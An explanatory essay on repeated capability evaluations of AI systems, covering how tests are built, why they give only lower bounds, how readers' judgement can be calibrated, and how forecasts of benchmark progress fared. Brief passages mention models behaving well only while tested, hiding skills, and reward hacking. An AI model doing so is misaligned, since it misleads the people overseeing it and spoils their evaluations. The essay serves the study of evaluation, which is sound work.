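# Repeated capability evaluations of AI systems: their effect on decision-makers' judgement and their drift from real conditions

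## What a capability evaluation is and when it is repeated

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, runs the system on them under stated conditions, and scores the results by a stated rule. AI developers need such tests because a modern model's abilities emerge from training and aren't programmed line by line. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers find out what a system can do only by testing it, and that testing doesn't always reveal it.

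*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluations from impact studies, which measure a system's effects on people and organisations once it is in use. For example, a capability evaluation might show that a model can diagnose a set of written cases, while an impact study would examine whether patients get better when their doctors use the model.

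### The parts of an evaluation

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes software called Inspect in which every evaluation has three pieces: a dataset of prompts with target answers, a solver that produces an answer to each prompt, and a scorer that grades the answers. The solver can be a single call to a model or a full agent, meaning a model that works in steps and uses tools along the way. That one piece therefore holds several things that can each change the result, and it helps to pull them apart. Doing so gives five parts:

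- the task set, which is the collection of problems;
- the model, in a particular version;
- the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory during a task;
- the effort that the evaluator spends on drawing out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation and which includes the time limit, the number of attempts, the budget and any tuning of prompts;
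- the scoring rule, which turns what the system did into a result.

Carro and colleagues give a more detailed account and caution that evaluators often confuse the quality they care about, such as correctness, with the formula used to measure it. Evaluators who do this can no longer ask whether the formula was a good choice.

### One coding task, from prompt to score

Terminal-Bench is a widely used test of agents that work at a computer's command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes its 89 tasks, which people wrote and checked. Each task has an instruction in plain language, a container (a sealed-off computing environment that starts in the same state every time), tests that check the outcome, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

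*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) uses the same format for longer jobs, such as repairing the software a robot uses to map its surroundings. The evaluator starts the container, which already holds the code, data and tools. The harness passes the model an instruction, which is its only specification of the job, and the model replies with a command. The harness runs the command inside the container and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. For example, the model might list the files, run the mapping program, read the error message, edit a script and run the program again. This loop continues for hundreds of steps, until the agent succeeds or runs out of time.

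Terminal-Bench scores each task as solved or not, and its main result is the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent solved. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives a baseline of 21 out of 36 tasks, or 58.33%, for OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, the harness that comes with the benchmark. This measurement is too imprecise to justify two decimal places. One more success would have added almost three percentage points, and if the 36 tasks are a fair sample of such work, the margin of error from chance alone is about 16 points either way. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* also gives credit for intermediate targets, so an agent that repaired half of the mapping software would earn some credit there, but none under the all-or-nothing rule.

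A pass rate depends on the whole test setup, not only the model. For its baseline on a later version of Terminal-Bench, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) names the model (qwen3.7-plus), the harness and its version (Claude Code 2.1.211), the time limit (five hours a trial) and the number of trials per task (three, which it averages). Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example of how much such details can affect the result. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. When a separate effort, Project Naptime, put the same model in a new harness, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

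The model is old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. A success shows that the system can do at least this much, but a failure is much weaker evidence of what it can't do, since a better harness or a larger budget might have led to success. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations give lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly states that current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Results are also hard to compare over time. A score may rise because the model improved, the harness improved, or the evaluator spent more, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes.

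Evaluators also differ over what a score should represent. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, distinguishes a plain average over questions from an estimate of how well a system has mastered particular skills, and warns that the two are not directly comparable. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) distinguish average performance, which takes many tasks to measure, from the best an agent can do with ample resources, which one well-chosen task may reveal.

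Their own experiment was of the latter kind. They told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, using the real forms and review process. The agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, when it had lost track of where some credentials were. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The experiment has all five parts of an evaluation, but its task set contains only one task, and the scoring consists largely of people reading the agent's logs. A single success shows that the task is feasible, but as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it provides little evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

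### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model may be able to write working malware yet decline nearly every request for it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the difference exact. Their model of capability comes from the theory of educational testing:

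P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, so a system whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. More capability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

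P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve is hill-shaped, so a system can fail by having too little of the tendency or too much. One test question offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A timid system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, and both get the question wrong although the arithmetic is easy for them.

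A rising capability score is easy to interpret, at least when the other parts of the test stay fixed, while a change in a propensity may be good for one task and bad for another. A model that recognises it is being tested can also distort a propensity test much more easily than a capability test, by behaving well for the length of the test. In a capability test, it can hide a skill it has but cannot fake one it lacks.

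That exposure explains why researchers had propensities in mind when they built several of the best methods for measuring and improving realism (the degree to which an evaluation resembles actual use in the respects that affect the result). Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often an AI judge, shown a test transcript beside a transcript of real use, picks the test transcript as the more realistic. Their main tests looked for reward hacking, in which a model games the check on its work instead of doing the work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a method of replaying recent user conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute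 and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran the tested model in the same kind of harness that programmers use.

These methods also work for capability evaluations, because they operate on prompts, tools and transcripts, which look the same whether the evaluator counts misdeeds or solved tasks. The findings carry over less easily, because if greater realism changes how often a model cheats, evaluators can't infer from that how it would change a pass rate.

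### When evaluations recur

A "staged" evaluation can mean one run at a fixed point in development or release, such as before a launch, or one that uses a constructed scenario rather than naturally occurring work. Petri, an automated auditing tool, produces tests that are often staged in both senses. One model invents a scenario and simulates the tools' responses for another, and developers use the results to decide what to report before a release. OpenAI's replay method is staged in its timing, but its prompts come from real users' conversations. It is best to use "staged evaluation" only for timing and "constructed" or "simulated" for the other sense.

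The earliest fixed points for evaluation come during training. Developers try to test often enough that each evaluation's assurance lasts until the next, and they look for precursors, which are lesser abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this approach is reliable. A dangerous ability can appear between two tests if the interval is too long, and it may appear at the same time as its supposed precursor.

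Developers often use a finished model internally before releasing it, which gives them another occasion to evaluate it. OpenAI used 120,000 records of GPT-5.4 agents working for its own employees to simulate the internal use of coding agents running on GPT-5.5. Before a public release, developers run the evaluations reported in the system card, the document they publish alongside a model. After release, they can repeat the same measurements on live traffic, as OpenAI did to check its forecasts.

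Outside groups also repeat evaluations on their own schedules. Kapoor and colleagues set up the CRUX project to regularly run experiments like the App Store one. According to Kevin Wei of RAND in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, the American think tank tests many models on many benchmarks to give policymakers an overview of the field. The test itself may change between repetitions. Kapoor and colleagues count Terminal-Bench among several popular benchmarks that received successors within two years, so a reader who follows a benchmark's scores over time may be comparing results from different sets of tasks.

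### Who runs them, who reads them, and what they read

Developers run many of these evaluations themselves and are among the first to read the results, since their launch decisions depend on them. They also have the best evidence of how people use the systems. OpenAI concedes that outside evaluators generally cannot see this evidence, because user conversations are private. These evaluators include government institutes such as UK AISI, non-profits such as METR, think tanks and university groups.

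Wei says that a policymaker may have only a minute to read a one-page summary, and that a number is of little use to them unless the evaluator ties it to a concrete account of the risk. He also worries that in a series of evaluations, each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the increases add up to a large one. The public mostly sees evaluations as headline scores and charts.

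Capability thresholds help make evaluation results usable for decision-makers. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for added safeguards. *Declare and Justify* describes the procedure for testing against one. The evaluator identifies a way in which the system could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model can do them, that triggers an action, such as withholding it from release. Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on the harness and on how much effort the evaluator makes. If a policy had set its threshold at half of the vulnerabilities in CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored far below it in one harness and well above it in another.

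A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only minutes for these tasks, and there may be many two-hour jobs outside the test that it cannot do. If the logarithm of human working time is used as the difficulty b in the capability formula above, the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter. Kapoor and colleagues note that METR's chart of time horizons has become one of the most cited pieces of evidence on AI progress among company leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts. However, METR can only measure the time horizon of models that still fail at some of its longer tasks.

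People who follow a chart like that, or a row of system cards, assume that the series improves their judgement and that the test still resembles real use. The first assumption means that after ten results they have a more accurate view of what AI systems can do, and of what the next one will do, than they had after one result. The second is disputed. Terminal-Bench presents its tasks as realistic, but *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often diverge from what developers actually do, so a high score may be a poor guide to routine work. Someone could learn to predict next year's pass rate almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent will do in an ordinary company's code.

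## What it would take for repeated evaluations to calibrate judgement

A person's judgement is calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so if someone gives an AI agent a 70% chance of coping with a company's accounts and the agent fails, that failure alone doesn't show that 70% was wrong.

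Being calibrated is different from being right often. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes J. P. Finley's 1884 report that more than 95% of his forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" had been correct. Tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would also have been right very often. Conversely, someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any toss will land.

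Confidence is how close a person's probabilities are to 0% or 100%, and it can be high or low whether or not the person is calibrated. Persuasion is a change of mind. Suppose an official reads ten system cards and raises their probability that such systems can do skilled office work unaided from 30% to 95%. The cards have persuaded the official, who is now calibrated only if about 95% of the claims to which they assign 95% turn out to be true. A survey of whether people changed their minds after an evaluation measures persuasion, but to measure calibration, researchers also need to know whether the claims turned out to be true.

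### The Brier score and its three parts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they believe. For events that either happen or don't, its modern form is:

BS = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for a forecaster who is completely certain of the wrong answer every time. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

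Forecasters get the best score on average by stating their real belief. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 0.7 and 0.30 if they say 1.

To find out why a score is good or bad, one can group the forecasts that stated the same probability. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), give the standard split:

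BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

resolution = (1/n) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

In these formulas, nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, fₖ is the probability they stated, ōₖ is the share of the events they forecast that happened, and ō is the share of all events that happened. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely cases from unlikely ones, and a larger value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen.

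Suppose someone gives each of ten events a probability of 0.9, and six of them happen. Their Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. The reliability term is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, the resolution is 0 because they gave every event the same probability, and the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If they had said 0.6 every time, they would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.24, but they still wouldn't have distinguished one event from another. A better forecaster might say 0.8 for five of the events, four of which happen, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.04 and scores 0.20.

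A forecaster can also have resolution without calibration. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained more often when the forecaster had given a higher probability, so the forecaster could partly tell wet periods from dry ones. But when the forecaster had said 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Such a forecaster can improve a great deal just by adjusting the stated probabilities to match how often it rained.

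Repeated evaluations could improve the reliability of a reader's judgement by showing, for example, that events the reader called 90% likely happen 60% of the time. They could also improve its resolution by helping the reader distinguish systems that can do a job from systems that can't.

### Where practice has produced calibrated judgement

Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals with well-calibrated judgement. The US National Weather Service began including probabilities of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

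Experiments on feedback also give some grounds for optimism. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and gave different groups different kinds of feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration, which compared people's stated probabilities with how often the events occurred, improved their calibration. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, people gave ranges that they expected to contain the next values of a series of numbers. Their ranges were too narrow at first and improved significantly after feedback.

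None of these people were judging AI systems, so how far the results carry over depends on how similar the circumstances are. The best-known account of which circumstances matter comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often flawed, and Gary Klein had spent much of his on experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition serves them well. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed that skilled intuition needs two things:

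- an environment of high validity, meaning that there are stable relationships between signs a person could notice and what happens next;
- an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice and feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition, because there are usually early signs that a floor will collapse or that an infection is starting. On their account, the future prices of individual stocks and long-term political events do not meet it. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that there has been a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

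A person's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he stayed just as confident about each new candidate. So people can read clear feedback and still not become calibrated.

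### The argument that repetition calibrates

The argument for repeated evaluations has five premises:

1. Readers commit to a forecast before they see the result.
2. They get prompt and clear feedback.
3. The result bears on what the system will do in actual use, and not only on its next score.
4. Each new result adds independent information.
5. The relation between score and use stays stable.

If all five premises hold, readers who attend to the feedback should become better calibrated about what AI systems can do. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

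Most readers of an evaluation don't write down a forecast first, so they can easily feel afterwards that the result was roughly what they expected, and then they have no error to learn from. Even a written forecast is of little use if it's unclear what would count as its coming true. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) gives the official meaning of a rain forecast as the probability of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a point in the area, generally the official rain gauge. Yet many of the almost 700 forecasters Murphy and Winkler surveyed used their own definitions.

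In one of their experiments, 14 forecasters in St. Louis gave the probability of rain at each of five gauges and the probability of rain anywhere in the area. The probability for the area can't be lower than the probability for any one gauge, since rain at a gauge is rain in the area, yet on about 8% of occasions the forecasters gave a lower number. They were professionals with years of practice, and a physical instrument measured what they were forecasting. There is no official measurement for a claim such as "this system can do a junior accountant's job", and two people who both give it 60% may have different events in mind.

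Feedback on a model's scores comes quickly, but feedback on its use is often slow. A developer can publish a benchmark result on the day of a release, but a company that adopts the model may need months to see whether its work has improved, and by then it will have changed other things too. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts in a similar position. They get ample feedback on short-term tasks, which supports their confidence, but delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgements.

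Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he had picked out and his predictions came true. AI policy has a milder version of this problem. If a developer withholds every system that crosses a capability threshold, nobody finds out which of those systems would have caused harm. A lack of incidents could then mean that the threshold was in the right place or that it was far too low.

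The number of forecasts matters too. Benson and Önkal's participants made 220 in all. Ten forecasts made at 90% confidence are enough to expose a large error, because a well-calibrated person would get six or fewer right only about once in 80 tries. Smaller errors take more forecasts to detect. Estimating how often someone's 90% forecasts come true to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 of them, even if the events are independent. Someone who makes one such forecast for each major model release would need many years. Forecasting the results of many separate tests is faster, but those forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together.

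How well a test result predicts performance in actual use depends on the tasks in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. An evaluator can expect about the same performance on further questions from that set, because ordinary statistics apply to samples from a fixed collection. But real attacks and real office work don't come from that collection, so applying the result to them requires a separate assumption that the tasks are a good proxy. Repeating the test does not check that assumption. If a test leaves out the hardest part of a job, a hundred more runs will only measure the easier part more precisely.

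### What one pass is worth, and what three are worth

The premises about independence and stability are easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.3 that a system can do a certain job in actual use. Among systems that can do the job, 90% pass the test, and among systems that can't, 10% pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability after a pass:

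P(capable | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79

In a group of 1,000 such systems, 270 of the 300 that can do the job would pass, as would 70 of the 700 that can't. That makes 340 passes, 270 of them from systems that can do the job.

A failure lowers the probability that a system is capable to about 0.05. If only half of the capable systems pass because of a poor harness, a failure lowers it only to about 0.19.

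Now suppose the test stays the same while the conditions of use drift away from it, and 40% of the systems that can't do the job now pass. Perhaps developers have trained their models on similar tasks, or the job now involves things the test never covered. The probability that a system that passes can do the job is now 0.27/(0.27 + 0.28), or about 0.49. A reader who doesn't know about the drift will still say 0.79 after each pass and be right only about half the time. Their reliability term is about 0.09, as large as that of the person who said 0.9 and was right six times in ten.

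A reader can't clearly see this from the scores alone. The share of all systems that pass rises from 34% to 55%, although the share that can do the job is still 30%. Someone who follows only the scores could easily conclude that AI systems had become more capable.

Repetition makes a large difference to the reader's confidence. The starting probability of 0.3 is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7, and each pass in the original example multiplies the odds by 9, because capable systems are nine times as likely to pass as incapable ones. Three independent passes multiply the odds by 729, which gives a probability of 0.997. But if the three tests share one flaw so completely that any system that passes one will pass them all, the second and third passes add no information, and the probability stays at 0.79, its value after the first pass.

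Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that 10% of incapable systems pass any one test. Half of these would pass every test because the answers to all three were in their training data, and the other half passed by luck that doesn't carry over to the next test. If capable systems still pass each test independently 90% of the time, the probability that a system with three passes is capable is about 0.86. A reader who treated the passes as independent would put the chance of being wrong at 0.3%, when it is about 14%.

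Kahneman and Klein write that subjective confidence often depends on how well the pieces of evidence fit together rather than on how good they are, so evidence that is both redundant and flimsy tends to make people too confident. Benchmarks with the same task format and harness will usually agree, and the agreement looks like confirmation. In a series of evaluations over time, each result usually comes from a new model, so a flaw that the tests share can distort the apparent trend as well as the verdict on any one system.

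### Calibrated about scores, calibrated about the world

Someone can be well calibrated about a model's benchmark scores and badly calibrated about how it will handle a company's software repairs. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help to explain why. Forecasting scores comes fairly close to meeting them, because earlier scores are usable signs of later ones, results come quickly, and a stated rule settles who was right. The main weaknesses are that there are few major releases to practise on and that benchmarks keep changing. Forecasting performance in use clearly falls short on feedback, but it's less clear whether it also falls short on validity. If test results are a regular guide to performance in use and people never see the outcomes, collecting outcomes would fix the problem, but if the relation is irregular, more feedback won't produce skill. Kahneman and Klein see that kind of irregularity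 in long-term political forecasting, where educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An agent's performance next month on a company's repair work is probably much more regular than that, but change across a whole industry over ten years may not be.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill that covers only some of a professional's tasks. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the analyst nor observers can easily see where the skill ends, and Kahneman considers this one source of overconfidence. Someone with an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores is in a similar position when a minister asks them how the next model will affect the labour market. Weather forecasters also have limits, and predict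 routine temperature and rain better than hail, but they typically decline to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein link that restraint to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

A careful reader of evaluations can reason explicitly, as in the Bayes example, instead of relying on intuition, and there is evidence that this helps. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. A rule weighs the same evidence the same way every time, which matters most when the evidence is weak. But a rule needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete, and the intuitive reader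 lacks much the same things. The formula in the Bayes example is simple, but it is hard to find out whether 10% or 40% of the incapable systems pass.

### Stating an evaluation's assumptions openly

Readers can't estimate those percentages unless evaluators tell them what the evaluation took for granted. Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, together with a justification for each, and that independent experts should review them. For tests of an existing model they list three:

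- the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the system could cause harm;
- the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, so that a system that fails the proxy could not do the real thing;
- the evaluators have drawn out the system's full capabilities.

They list seven more assumptions for claims about future models, including that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable and forecast accurately. They think some of these may be justifiable for misuse by people, where evaluators have to find only what an attacker could find. They see no current way to justify several of them for systems acting on their own.

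In the Bayes example, the assumptions about proxy tasks and full capabilities both support the figure of 90%, the share of capable systems that pass. That is the right figure to support if the worry is missing a dangerous system. The 10% of incapable systems that pass gets less attention on this list, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. A test that serves this purpose well can serve a company deciding whether to rely on an agent badly. The company's worry is that an incapable system will pass, so it would want the evaluator to state why a system that passes could be expected to do the job.

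Publishing assumptions has drawbacks. A detailed list of possible harms might give attackers ideas, and Barnett and Thiergart would exempt anything that is unsafe to release. The list could also become a formality that developers copy from one system card to the next, which is a reason to have outsiders review it. Barnett and Thiergart's most contentious proposal is that development should stop if a developer can't justify the assumptions, and they believe that many currently can't be justified. People who reject that proposal can still support disclosure, because readers need to know the assumptions whether or not failing to justify them stops development.

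Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators could earn some trust in their forecasts by building a track record, but that none existed in 2024 and there may not be many generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. Publishing the assumptions behind an evaluation would help people learn more from each generation. If an evaluator states before a release that about one in ten incapable systems would pass, and later use suggests four in ten, readers know which number to change and can reinterpret earlier results. If the evaluator had published only the pass, readers would know that something was wrong but not which part of the evaluation to correct.

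## Whether forecasts of AI progress improve as results arrive

Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI benchmark results before the results came in. These are the most direct evidence of whether expectations about AI become more accurate as evaluations accumulate. The first forecasts were far too low, and some later ones were close. But the later forecasters were mostly different people predicting results on different tests, so the smaller errors don't by themselves show that anyone learned.

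### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from high school to professional level. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, but the best scores were 50.3% and about 68%. The forecasters had given scores that high very little probability. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, while recognition of images altered to fool the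 system improved somewhat more slowly.

The size of the forecasters' error on MATH depended on the closing date. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the best score until then was about 7%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought a wider spread might have brought the MMLU result within his range, but he was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, for an estimate without that limit. Even for 2026, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3%.

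Forecasters then had a year's results to learn from. Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH outcome of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU outcome at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which gives the MMLU outcome as 86.4%, describes the second year as another underestimate, but that is wrong for his MATH forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were far off on MMLU again, although the first year's results had shown that their forecasts were too low on both.

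Steinhardt had published his reasons as well as his numbers, so he could check his reasoning against the results too. He had foreseen most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Finding a mistake like that can improve the next forecast in ways that knowing only the size of the error can't.

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that a system had just reached. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

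The forecasters didn't raise their probabilities enough. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports how the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's first 38 questions. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while domain experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. All four misses probably have the same cause, which is that forecasters underestimated the general pace of AI progress.

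Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. On the MATH benchmark, assuming no change would have been much less accurate than the participants' forecasts.

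### Close forecasts for 2025

Three years later, a different group of forecasters did much better. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers. Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and X account. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

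| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
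| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench miss, based on the few dozen people who explained their answers. Some expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

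The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25%, up from 2%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median from after it was closer but about 10% too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after, so this is close to a natural experiment on how one striking result changes expectations. Some of the overshoot may have come from OpenAI's own measurement, since Epoch AI's evaluations, which were used to resolve the question, gave o3 about 18.7%.

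Forecasters can also overestimate progress on a benchmark that developers care about. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on the same test by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The survey's organisers opened a new one for 2026, covering benchmark scores, revenue, the help AI gives its users, and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, and the full results will come only after the year ends. One early sign comes from Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the 2025 survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon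 METR reported that year would be 24 hours, which is beyond what METR's current tasks can measure reliably. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that this forecast already looked clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer she decided that AI had proved her wrong, but on checking she found the case was more ambiguous.

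### The same people, asked again

FRI's later project avoids one weakness of these comparisons by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that answers a new survey every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, and a sample of the public also takes part.

In the first survey, in summer 2025, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. FRI asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and reported the changes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18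 to 7.25.

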